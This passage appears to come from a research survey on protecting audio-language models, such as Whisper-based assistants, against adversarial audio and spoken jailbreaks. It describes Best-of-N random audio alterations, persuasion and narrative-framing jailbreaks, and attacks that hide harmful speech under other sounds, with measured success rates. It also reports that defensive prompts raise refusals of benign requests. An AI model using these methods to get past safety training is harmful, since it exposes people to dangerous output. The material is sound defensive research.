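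Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the transfer test that is missing for Qwen2-Audio. They computed perturbations on OpenFlamingo, which combines the same CLIP encoder with a different language model, and then gave the perturbed images to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5 with the original encoder but was 108.8 with the robust one.

### Carrying the objective over to speech

Nobody appears to have published a Whisper encoder trained with this objective alone. The closest work is TransferBreaker, the fine-tuning method for speech recognizers, which includes a penalty of the same form. TransferBreaker combines that penalty with a loss on the correct transcript, so it still needs transcripts, and it updates the whole recognizer.

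*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) describes PGD training for an encoder that represents a speaker's voice so that a synthesizer can imitate it. That encoder summarizes a recording in one vector, much as CLIP can summarize an image. Whisper's encoder instead produces a sequence of vectors, which complicates the objective.

#### A sequence instead of a summary

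LLaVA receives many vectors per image, but Schlarmann and colleagues applied their loss only to the one that summarizes the whole image. Including the others took more memory and didn't improve the results. Whisper's encoder has no summary vector, so the simplest version for speech would average over all 1,500 positions in the 30-second window:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \frac{1}{1500}\sum_{t=1}^{1500}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)_t-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)_t\big\|_2^2 .$$

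This average could hide the changes that matter most. A word lasting 0.3 seconds takes up 15 positions, or 1% of the window. If a perturbation moves those 15 vectors by a squared distance of 100 each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 1. A squared distance of 1 at every position gives the same average. That spread-out change might have no effect on the answer, while the concentrated one could turn "film" into "firm". A developer could instead penalize the short stretch of the recording where the output moves most.

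Padding makes the problem worse. For a three-second question, 1,350 of the 1,500 positions are padding, so an average over the whole window mostly measures the encoder's output for silence. Leaving the padding out of the average would also be risky, because noise in the speech can affect the padding vectors through self-attention, and an attacker can use those vectors if the connector passes them on. An attacker can also send a longer recording and put sound where the padding would have been.

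#### Shifts and added sound

Shifting a recording by 20 milliseconds moves its content by one position in the encoder's output. A listener wouldn't notice, but the formula compares vectors position by position and could produce a large difference. The training target for a shifted recording should therefore be the original encoder's output for the same shifted recording without the attacker's noise.

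*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that adversarial audio computed without allowing for time shifts stopped working when it was shifted. Someone playing noise from a loudspeaker can't control its timing exactly, so they need a perturbation that works at many offsets. A defence trained only on such shift-tolerant noise would leave a stronger option to an attacker who uploads a file, because they can control the alignment.

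The 0.64-second sound in *Muting Whisper* is played before the speech, which moves the speech 32 positions later in the encoder's output. Training against it would require adding an optimized sound to the start of each recording and comparing each speech vector with the original vector 32 positions earlier. The developer would also have to choose a target for the added sound, perhaps the original encoder's output for silence.

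#### How large a change to allow

A fixed cap can make the objective impossible to satisfy for quiet speech. If no sample in a recording exceeds 0.02, a cap of 0.02 lets the attacker cancel the recording completely, and no encoder could recover the original output from the silence that remains. Even in a louder recording, the attacker could erase or replace a faint consonant. The training for the speaker encoder used a cap of 5% of each recording's maximum amplitude, which prevents complete cancellation but may still be too large for the quietest sounds.

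The developer could apply the budget to the spectrogram instead of the waveform, but a waveform budget more closely matches what an attacker can do. Whisper's spectrogram is logarithmic, so it reflects relative changes in energy. Raising the amplitude of a nearly silent moment from 0.0001 to 0.001 multiplies its energy by 100, whereas raising speech from 0.1 to 0.101 increases its energy by only 2%. A small cap on spectrogram changes could therefore exclude a faint noise in a pause that a waveform attacker can easily add. It could also allow spectrograms that no recording would produce, since neighbouring columns come from overlapping slices of sound and can't vary independently.

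### The nearest results on audio

Two experiments applied related objectives to encoders that map several kinds of input, including images and sound, into one shared space. The audio tests used ESC-50, a collection of short environmental sounds such as barking dogs, and the encoder had to match each sound to its text label. Neither experiment tested the audio encoder on speech or connected it to a language model.

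Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, froze an encoder called UniBind and trained a small network to correct its output. They compared three losses: the squared distance to the clean output, a classification loss using labels, and a contrastive loss that pulls clean and perturbed examples of the same class together. They generated the training attacks in advance, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the attacks couldn't adapt as the small network changed.

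*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) came closer to the proposal for speech by applying the Robust CLIP objective to LanguageBind's audio encoder. A second stage used labels to align clean and perturbed sounds with text. The table gives the share of sounds classified correctly.

| Study | Training (audio only) | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao, Ren and colleagues | none | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
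| | squared distance | 19.5% | 22.5% | 28.2% | 30.9% |
| | classification | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| | contrastive | 63.5% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Lu | none | 94.75% | 19.45% | 14.25% | not reported |
| | Robust CLIP objective, trained at 2/255 | 88.25% | 38.50% | 17.25% | not reported |
| | Robust CLIP objective, trained at 4/255 | 83.75% | 26.25% | 14.50% | not reported |
| | both stages, trained at 2/255 | 88.50% | 41.25% | 18.00% | not reported |
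| | both stages, trained at 4/255 | 92.50% | 34.25% | 18.00% | not reported |

The calibration results for squared distance and classification can't be measuring worst-case robustness. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the worst attack can't rise with the budget, but here it does. With the squared-distance loss, the system even classified attacked sounds better than clean ones. The small network may have learned to undo the specific attacks used in training and become worse at handling clean sounds as a result.

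Correcting the output of a frozen encoder is also limited because, if a perturbed dog bark and a clean siren produce the same vector, no later network can distinguish them. Liao, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough when an attack badly corrupts its output.

Lu's results give the Robust CLIP objective some support at the smaller budget. Training at 2/255 raised accuracy under attack from 19.45% to 38.50% but lowered accuracy on clean sounds by 6.5 percentage points. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy against attacks of that size only from 14.25% to 14.50%. That difference is one sound if the test used a fifth of ESC-50's 2,000 recordings, as the reported data split implies.

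These attacks may also have been weak. Liao, Ren and colleagues tested the undefended LanguageBind with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and measured an audio accuracy of 4.1% at 4/255, compared with 14.25% in Lu's tests. A stronger attack might therefore make Lu's trained encoders misclassify some of the sounds they classified correctly.

On images, the same training at 2/255 raised LanguageBind's accuracy under attack from 9.12% to 42.49%, a larger gain than on audio. Lu trained for one pass through each dataset, which would be about 1,600 recordings for audio and more than a million photographs for images, so the difference doesn't show that audio encoders are harder to protect. A longer run on more audio would be a better test.

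### Does matching the original encoder limit robustness?

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, object that requiring the new encoder to match the original one limits how robust it can become. A plausible reason is that the original output may depend on faint details that a small perturbation can erase. An encoder trained to match the original has to reproduce the effect of those details on clean inputs, while one trained without this requirement could learn to ignore them.

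Their alternative is to start from an encoder adversarially trained on images and text from the web, then train the connector and language model to work with it. They compared several encoders in LLaVA using a stronger attack at 8/255, twice the training budget. The figures below are for images, averaged over two captioning and four question-answering tests.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
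|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet classification | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The encoder trained on web data did better than Robust CLIP on every measure, with and without an attack. Adversarial training of the connector and language model then raised the scores under attack further, to 43.5% and 30.2%. Malik and colleagues also report that their models produced much less toxic text under visual jailbreak attacks, though they were not trained specifically against jailbreaks.

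The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matching requirement, because the web-trained encoder also had far more adversarial training than Robust CLIP's two passes through ImageNet, and its training included text. The encoder trained on ImageNet classification wasn't required to match CLIP either, yet it did worse than Robust CLIP on every measure. It was a smaller model, so this isn't a clean test either, but removing the requirement is evidently not enough to outperform Robust CLIP. A fair experiment would train the same encoder on the same data with and without the requirement, then fit a new connector and language model to each.

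For audio, the choice depends partly on whether the language model already exists. Someone protecting a finished product has good reason to match the encoder's original output, because otherwise they would have to retrain at least the connector. The output to match is that of the product's own encoder, which may differ from the public Whisper if the developer fine-tuned it. A developer building a new audio-language model has to train the connector anyway. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes fine-tuning the large-v3 encoder on about 20 million samples of speech, music and other sounds before connecting it to a language model. Adversarial training could be done at the same point, without requiring the encoder to reproduce Whisper's original vectors.

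## Best-of-N: random audio alterations and training on the same alterations

A stable encoder makes it harder to compute a damaging perturbation, but an attacker without gradients can still keep trying random alterations of a request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced this attack and used it to jailbreak every model tested. The alterations include noise and changes of speed, which developers already use in noise-augmented training. An obvious defence is to train a model to refuse requests altered in the same way. This would probably make each try less likely to succeed, but the attacker could try more times or use alterations that the training left out.

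### The original attack

Hughes and colleagues combined six alterations of the audio: speed, pitch, volume, background speech, background noise and music. The speed ranged from about a third of normal to triple, and the pitch moved by up to about 20 semitones in either direction, though most of the random changes were much milder. People read aloud 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the researchers tried each request up to 7,200 times. A language model flagged possible successes, which the researchers then checked by hand. They counted a response as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

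The attack succeeded on 59% of the requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's Realtime interface, and 87% for DiVA, an open model that combines Whisper's encoder with Llama 3. All four models are from 2024.

Repetition alone accounts for some of these successes. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so sending the same recording many times can eventually produce a harmful answer. Over 500 tries, however, altered recordings succeeded on 3 times as many requests as unaltered ones for GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many for Gemini Pro. The attack still worked when the models always chose the most likely token, although its success rate fell more on audio than on text or images.

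Trying a single alteration once raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models' training may already include common alterations like these. In a smaller comparison on Gemini Flash, combining six alterations worked better than combining four.

Recordings that had succeeded once usually failed when replayed. When Hughes and colleagues replayed each one to Gemini Flash 200 times, the model gave a harmful answer in 15% of replays on average, with a median of only about 2%. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same alterations cut the success rate about tenfold. The alterations also didn't transfer well to other requests, as none of 480 random combinations worked on more than 4% of the requests.

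This unreliability matters little to an attacker, who needs only one harmful answer, but it makes the attack hard to train against. Hughes and colleagues suggest collecting successful attacks as training data. If a typical successful recording works again only 2% of the time, much of that data would be recordings that succeeded by luck, and training on them might help little more than training on random alterations. The recordings that work reliably seem to depend on precise details of the sound, so learning to refuse them may not protect against others.

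Hughes and colleagues passed 1,804 altered recordings, half of them successful jailbreaks, through a Whisper encoder and found no separation between the outputs for successes and failures. They reduced the outputs to three dimensions before looking for groups, which could have hidden a subtle difference.

### How success grows with the number of tries

If every try has the same independent probability $p$ of success, the probability that at least one of $N$ tries succeeds is

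$$S(N) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 2\%$, an attacker has a 33% chance of at least one success in 20 tries and a 98% chance in 200. An attack that looks weak in a single test can therefore be almost certain to work for someone who runs an automated script for a few minutes.

The measured success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. Hughes and colleagues fitted them with a power law,

$$-\log S(N) = a N^{-b},$$

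where $S(N)$ is now the share of requests jailbroken within $N$ tries, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. For audio, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

For text requests to GPT-4o, the attack success rate $S$ grew slowly, from 49% after 100 tries to 74% after 1,000 and 89% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries divided $-\log S$ by about 2.4. The success probability $p$ can't be the same for every request and try, because reaching 49% in 100 tries would require $p \approx 0.7\%$, which would give 99.9% after 1,000.

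The likely reason is that some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few tries, so most later tries go to requests with a much smaller chance of success. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of tries needed per request varied by orders of magnitude and was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 100 tries jailbreaks about as many additional requests as going from 100 to 1,000.

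### Training a model to refuse altered requests

Augmentation-based safety training pairs randomly altered harmful speech with refusals and randomly altered harmless speech with helpful answers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim H,\;t\sim T}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x)),r)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)\sim B,\;t\sim T}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x)),h)\big].$$

Here $H$ contains harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $r$, $B$ contains harmless requests paired with helpful answers $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the harmless examples. As in noise-augmented training, $t$ is a random alteration.

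For the assistant that must not reveal spoilers, the program might take a recording of "How does the film end?", speed it up, add café chatter and train the model to answer "Sorry, I can't help with that." It would then alter "When does the film start?" in a similar way and train the model to give the time. Each recording gets a new random alteration every time it is used in training.

The altered harmless recordings keep the model from learning to refuse whenever it hears chatter. The background sounds in training also need to vary. Hughes and colleagues used the same three background files in every attack and changed only their loudness, so a model trained on those files could resist this version of the attack and still fail with other sounds.

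Hughes and colleagues do not report a test of training on the same alterations, and neither do Feng and colleagues, who tested Best-of-N on newer models in 2026. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained with random noise, but their training apparently included no refusals.

#### What a tenfold reduction is worth

Suppose the training cuts the probability of success per try from 2% to 0.2%. The attacker's 200 tries now succeed 33% of the time instead of 98%, the same rate that 20 tries achieved before. With 2,000 tries, the attacker is back at 98%. When $p$ is small, the formula is close to

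$$S(N) \approx 1-e^{-Np},$$

which depends only on the product $Np$. Dividing the probability by ten therefore forces the attacker to make ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

How much this helps depends on how many tries the attacker can make. A company that limits queries or suspends suspicious accounts might stop someone before 2,000 tries, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no such limit. In Feng and colleagues' tests, processing and judging 20 recordings with altered voices took about 31 seconds, so 2,000 would take under an hour at the same pace.

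The same tenfold reduction looks less impressive when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The attack succeeds on 45% of requests within 20 tries and on 59% within 200. If training divides both probabilities by ten, the rate at 200 tries falls to 44%. The attacker still needs about ten times as many tries for the same result, but the success rate at 200 tries drops by only 15 points. It dropped by 65 points when every request had a 2% chance.

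An attacker can also reduce the number of tries needed by adding a spoken preamble to the request. Hughes and colleagues optimized the wording of these preambles to work on many requests. One preamble cut the number of tries needed to reach the same success rate from 6,000 to 31 on Gemini Pro and to 24 on Gemini Flash. These 194-fold and 250-fold reductions would more than cancel a tenfold improvement from training, unless the training also made the preamble less effective.

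The attacker can also use the model's earlier answers to choose alterations, instead of choosing them at random. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this to steer the search away from alterations that lead to refusals, and limits the alterations to a range that preserves the meaning of the request. The formula for independent tries doesn't apply to such an attack, because the chance of success can rise as the attacker learns which alterations work. Hughes and colleagues expected that this kind of search would have difficulty improving on random tries, since small changes to a successful recording usually made it less effective.

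### Ten open models, twenty tries each

Feng and colleagues tested ten open audio-language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and converted them to synthetic speech. The models always chose the most likely token, so an alteration could succeed only by changing which token that was, not through random sampling.

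They ran Best-of-N in two versions, each with 20 tries per request. The signal version changed properties such as speed, pitch, loudness, noise, echo and compression. The voice version changed the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. In both versions, the first try used the plain recording and the other 19 used altered ones.

Three other attacks each made a single attempt with a rewritten request. One used a conventional text jailbreak spoken aloud, another put the request in a narrative frame, and the third placed it among harmless tasks.

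Feng and colleagues also tested two defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. The first, VoiceShield, is a Whisper-based classifier that blocks recordings it labels malicious. The second, a defensive prompt, is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
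| Attack success, plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, signal changes (20 tries) | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Attack success, voice and language changes (20 tries) | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Attack success, narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Attack success, spoken text jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Attack success, request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
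| Benign refusal rate | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Voice and language changes were the most successful attack, but narrative framing came close with a single try and was much faster. Preparing the audio, getting an answer and judging it took an average of 11.9 seconds per request for narrative framing, 58.5 seconds for the signal version of Best-of-N and 74.8 seconds for the voice version. Plain speech took 3.3 seconds.

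VoiceShield blocked almost all the spoken text jailbreaks but barely affected the voice version of Best-of-N. The defensive prompt made every attack less successful, but the models then refused nearly half the harmless requests. These requests can mention sensitive subjects such as drugs or fraud, which makes them harder to judge than everyday questions. This may explain why the models refused 17.1% of them even without a defense.

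The prompt's effect varied greatly between models. For MiDashengLM, it cut the voice version's success rate from 60% to 23%, while the benign refusal rate rose only from 5% to 14%. For the larger MOSS-Audio model, the benign refusal rate rose from 12% to 59%. For the smaller one, the voice version's success rate rose from 12% to 22%.

#### Does refusing plain speech carry over?

The individual results suggest that much of the protection against signal changes may come from ordinary refusal training. The table below splits the undefended models into two groups of five by how often they answered plain harmful speech.

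| Attack success on plain speech | Average with signal changes | Average with voice and language changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | 5.2% | 33.0% |
| 6% to 22% | 39.4% | 58.6% |

The models that reliably refused plain speech also refused most requests with altered signals. With only ten models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. One of the five safest models on plain speech refused 56% of harmless requests, so its low attack success rates partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The pattern is still a good reason to compare augmentation-based safety training with safety fine-tuning on the same recordings without alterations.

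Better word recognition would probably have helped little against the signal version, because the altered speech was easy for a good recognizer to transcribe. Whisper large-v3 had an average word error rate of only 1.9% on a sample of 160 signal-altered recordings, and in the main experiment Feng and colleagues replaced requests whose altered recordings exceeded 25%. The attack success rate still rose from 7.1% to 22.3%. Some of the tested models may recognize speech less well than Whisper, so better recognition might help them more.

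### Noise and speed don't cover accent, language or emotion

A model trained on altered speech learns from the changes its developer included. Robustness to signal changes doesn't guarantee robustness to changes of voice and language. Jailbreaks using signal changes succeeded on 1% of requests for Qwen3-Omni and 3% for Fun-Audio-Chat, while those using voice and language changes succeeded on 24% and 44%, respectively.

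Language probably accounts for much of this difference. Feng and colleagues chose among ten languages and translated the request when the choice wasn't English. By their counts, 1,717 of the 1,900 altered recordings in the voice version were in another language, so the 45.8% success rate can't show how well accents or emotions work by themselves. They also examined how often each feature appeared among the successful recordings, but caution that these proportions don't measure each feature's effect.

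To refuse both a question and its translation, the model also has to connect the refusal to their shared meaning. Speeding up "How does the film end?" leaves the words the same, so the model can learn to give the same refusal to those words. The German version has different words, which the encoder has to represent differently for the model to understand the question. Training on faster or noisier English does not teach the model to connect the refusal to the meaning, although a model may already have learned that connection from multilingual text.

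Accent and emotion usually leave the words unchanged, so a model might handle them with less additional training. The evidence on how dangerous these changes are is mixed. Among the studies that Feng and colleagues survey, one found that synthetic non-native accents jailbroke models more often than native accents, and another found higher success with moderately expressed emotion. Hughes and colleagues found that changing the voice raised the success rate by at most 5 points on the Gemini models, but they measured single tries, and a small increase could matter over many tries.

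A developer can add noise to an existing recording with simple audio processing, but needs new recordings or a speech synthesizer to cover accents and emotions, and translation as well to cover other languages. Including every combination would be impractical, since Feng and colleagues' choices for the voice version alone allow 3,780. The developer would have to train on a sample and rely on the refusals carrying over to the rest. Neither study tested whether they do.

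The harmless half of the training data needs the same range of voices as the harmful half. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse requests because of the speaker's accent, as happened with synthetic voices in Alexos and colleagues' experiment. An average refusal rate on harmless requests could miss this problem if the test included few speakers with that accent, so the developer would need to measure the rate separately for each accent and language.

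## Why jailbreaks carried by the spoken words pass through

Best-of-N changes how a request sounds, so a developer can at least train on the same kinds of change. There is little reason to expect this training to stop a jailbreak that works through the meaning of the spoken words, such as the narrative framing that succeeded on 37.6% of harmful requests in tests by Feng and colleagues.

### The argument

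The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Perturbation training asks the model to treat a slightly altered recording like the original.
2. A semantic spoken jailbreak is a different utterance, clearly spoken, and not a slightly altered recording of the plain request.
3. Training on altered versions of the plain request therefore places no constraint on the answer to the jailbreak.

The two utterances in the film example differ by far more than a cap of 0.02 per sample allows. Suppose "How does the film end?" and "Let's write a scene in which an usher tells a friend how the film ends" both have a typical amplitude of 0.1. If their samples are unrelated, the difference between them has an amplitude of about 0.14, which gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of −3 dB. The cap keeps that ratio at 14 dB or above. A cap large enough to include the usher scene would also include "When does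 the film start?", and the model would then be trained to refuse that question too.

A developer could include the usher scene in the training data. If the model is trained to refuse it, this amounts to safety fine-tuning with noise added. If the training target is a correct transcript or a stable encoder output, the training could even make the jailbreak more reliable in a noisy room.

### A perfect encoder

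If an encoder always recovered the exact spoken words, optimized perturbations and background noise would have no effect. But the language model would receive the same input as if the user had typed the request, so any text jailbreak that works on the model and can be read aloud would still work.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, turn this idea into a bound. They compare the model's internal vectors for written jailbreaks with its vectors for the same jailbreaks read aloud. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\delta$, then

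$$\big|P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\big| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

The two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With the perfect encoder, $\delta$ is zero and the probabilities are equal. Once $\delta$ reaches 2, the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing, since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1.

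Chen and colleagues tested five models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Three automated methods rewrote the requests. PAP uses persuasion, AutoDAN-Turbo develops its own strategies, and ReNeLLM places the request inside another task, such as completing code. A speech synthesizer then read the rewritten requests aloud. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. The bound also applies to the average of these scores. The table covers the two models for which the paper estimates the divergence.

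| Model | Method | Estimated divergence | Largest difference the bound allows | Score, written | Score, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

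The Qwen results fit the bound, though the estimates may be too low because Chen and colleagues compressed the vectors to 15 dimensions before comparing them, which can hide differences. The wider pattern doesn't depend on these estimates. Across all five models, plain spoken requests scored 0.05 on average and spoken PAP jailbreaks scored 0.70.

InteractiveOmni was much safer with speech than with text, apparently because it represents the two differently and not because it had learned to refuse. ReNeLLM's jailbreaks lose brackets and line breaks when a synthesizer reads them aloud, which probably explains their lower scores on Qwen2.5-Omni. They still scored 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.69 on GPT-4o-audio, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most capable models they tested. Poor understanding of speech therefore gives some accidental protection, and training that improves recognition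 could remove it.

### How much of the work the words do

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing eight attacks on 12 models with 246 harmful requests. It classes DeepInception, ICA, DAN and PAP as text jailbreaks read aloud, and the other four as attacks that originate in audio. The table instead sorts all eight by what they change.

| Attack | What it mainly changes | Versions or rounds per request | Average attack success |
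|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain speech) | nothing | 1 | 21.5% |
| DeepInception | words: nested fiction | 1 | 21.8% |
| ICA | words: earlier examples of compliance | 3 | 22.8% |
| DAN | words: an assumed persona | 1 | 42.3% |
| PAP | words: persuasion | 40 | 90.4% |
| SSJ | words: divided between text and speech | 1 | 88.9% |
| AdvWave, black-box version | words: repeated rewriting | 30 | 96.2% |
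| AMSE | sound: edits and accents | 18 | 45.4% |
| Best-of-N | sound: random combined edits | 600 | 54.2% |

The three most successful attacks in the table all worked through words, so perturbation training would not have covered any of them. Peng and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to direct manipulation of the signal and cite AdvWave as the clearest case, but in the black-box version they ran, GPT-4o rewords the request over 30 rounds.

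The number of attempts also matters. A PAP attack counted as successful if any of 40 persuasive versions worked, and successful attacks took 12.7 rounds on average. DeepInception used one fixed template and did no better than plain speech. ICA's longest recordings averaged 330 seconds, longer than many of the models could process.

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, come closest to separating the effect of the words from that of the delivery. They presented DeepInception's narratives as text, in a neutral synthetic voice, and in five speaking styles, such as authoritative or friendly. They also synthesized the plain requests in neutral and urgent voices. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench.

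| Model | Plain request, neutral voice | Plain request, urgent voice | Narrative, written | Narrative, neutral voice | Narrative, best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 1.6% | 40.0% | 47.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3% | 5.6% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | not reported | not reported | 76.7% | 62.3% | 70.3% |

For GPT-4o, the narrative raised the success rate by 46 percentage points in the same neutral voice, and the best speaking style added another 19. That second figure somewhat overstates the effect of delivery, because it comes from picking the best of five styles afterwards; the average over the styles was 60.1%. For Gemini, the narrative added 84 points and the delivery added almost nothing. An urgent voice barely raised the success rate of plain requests.

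In their abstract, Yu and colleagues link a 98.26% success rate on Gemini to the narrative format, but that figure comes from a different experiment, which combined AdvWave's rewriting with styled speech. AdvWave had already reached 89.61% in a standard voice.

Qwen2.5-Omni again resists attacks largely by accident. It refused in only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks. In the rest, it stopped early, repeated itself or did both. Training that made it process speech more steadily could turn some of those failed attacks into successful jailbreaks.

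#### An early example from ChatGPT

Long text jailbreaks can fail in speech for practical reasons, as Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. They played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone running the ChatGPT app. The app answered 23.3% of 30 forbidden questions when they asked directly, but only 3.3% when they added well-known text jailbreaks. Those prompts took an average of 171 seconds to read aloud, and the app sometimes started answering during a pause, before it heard the question. It also refused most of these prompts even when the question was as harmless as a simple sum, which suggests that a filter recognized the prompts.

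Short fictional framings took about eight seconds and succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the low success rate of the long prompts was poor evidence that speech was safe. Shen and colleagues treat the app's voice mode as end-to-end. If it was still transcribing speech first, as ChatGPT's earlier voice modes did, the experiment is even closer to the perfect-encoder case.

### Accent, emotion, language and mixed sound

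Some attacks change both the words and the sound, or change the sound in ways that carry meaning. Whether training could defend against them depends on which change makes the attack succeed.

An accent changes the delivery of a request, and its average effect on jailbreak success is small. In Peng and colleagues' tests, plain requests succeeded on average 22.1% of the time in both the default American voice and a British accent, 23.8% in an Australian accent and 24.5% in an Indian one. Some individual models showed large changes, in both directions. The Australian accent raised the success rate against Spirit LM from 27.2% to 40.2%, while the British accent halved the rate against SALMONN, from 38.6% to 19.1%. A developer can cover accents by adding accented speech to the training data.

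The same holds for emotion and speaking style, but Yu and colleagues' results show a limit to what such training could achieve. If GPT-4o Realtime learned to ignore speaking style completely, it would answer styled narratives as it answers neutral ones, and the attack would still succeed 47.3% of the time. Gemini would barely improve.

Switching languages changes the words but keeps the meaning. Peng and colleagues found that changing the language affected success rates much more than changing the accent. On average it lowered success rates, which they attribute to limited training data in languages other than English. An attacker who can try several languages may still benefit from the variation, which could help explain why the voice and language version of Best-of-N did so well. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, one fictional framing succeeded 73.3% of the time in both English and Chinese,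 compared with 23.3% and 30.0% for direct questions, so the framing mattered far more than the language. The training would need translated requests to cover a change of language, as it would against Best-of-N.

Mixed sound is harder to classify. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, tested three kinds of recording:

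- **Dialogue.** Two speakers discuss something harmful, and a harmless-looking written question asks the model to act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful response in 63.9% of cases. The words do the work, so this is another semantic jailbreak.
- **Overlapping speech.** A harmful utterance overlaps with a harmless one. Gemini wrongly approved 37.3% of these recordings when asked, for example, whether they were suitable for a child. Here the words carry the harm and the signal helps to hide it, since speeding up the harmful voice raised the failure rate from 42% to 61% on a sample of 100.
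- **Harmful background sound.** Harmless speech plays over sounds such as violence. Gemini approved 88.6% of these. The words are innocent, and the harm lies in what the sound means.

The results for overlapping speech and background sound measure how often models fail to flag harmful audio, so they aren't jailbreak rates. But flagging such audio conflicts with noise-augmented training, which teaches a model that background sound shouldn't change its output. A model that has learned to ignore a second voice is less likely to act on a request hidden in it, but also less likely to warn a parent about it. To cover these cases, the training data would need harmful sounds and voices paired with warnings, and harmless ones paired with ordinary answers.

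### Could refusal training teach wider refusal?

The argument about invariance considers only which recordings the training covers. Alexos and colleagues' adversarial training used refusals as its targets, and it could change the language model as well as its response to perturbed audio. A perturbation and a fictional story both make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word such as "Sure", so a model that learns to refuse despite the perturbation might also get better at refusing despite the story.

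To test whether adversarial training also helps a model refuse jailbreaks carried by the spoken words, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same harmful requests, one with adversarial perturbations and one without. Both copies would then be tested on clean recordings of narrative and persuasive jailbreaks that were not in their training data, and on harmless requests in the same form, such as "Let's write a scene in which an usher tells a friend when the film starts." If the adversarially trained copy refused more of the jailbreaks than the other copy but no more of the harmless requests, its training would have taught wider refusal. Neither Alexos and colleagues, who tested plain harmful requests with and without perturbations, nor any of the studies in this section ran this comparison.

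There is better evidence that refusal training helps when its examples contain harm hidden in the words. Yang and colleagues built SALMONN-Guard by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 10,000 examples of their three kinds of recording, including 1,828 harmless ones. The harmful instructions in training were new, and for each kind of attack they were inspired by a different benchmark from the one used in the test. Attack success on dialogues fell from 87.0% for the original model to 14.1% for the guard. Success also fell for two attacks missing from the guard's training, from 23.2% to 0% for SSJ, which divides a request between text and speech, and from 33% to 3% for edited speech.

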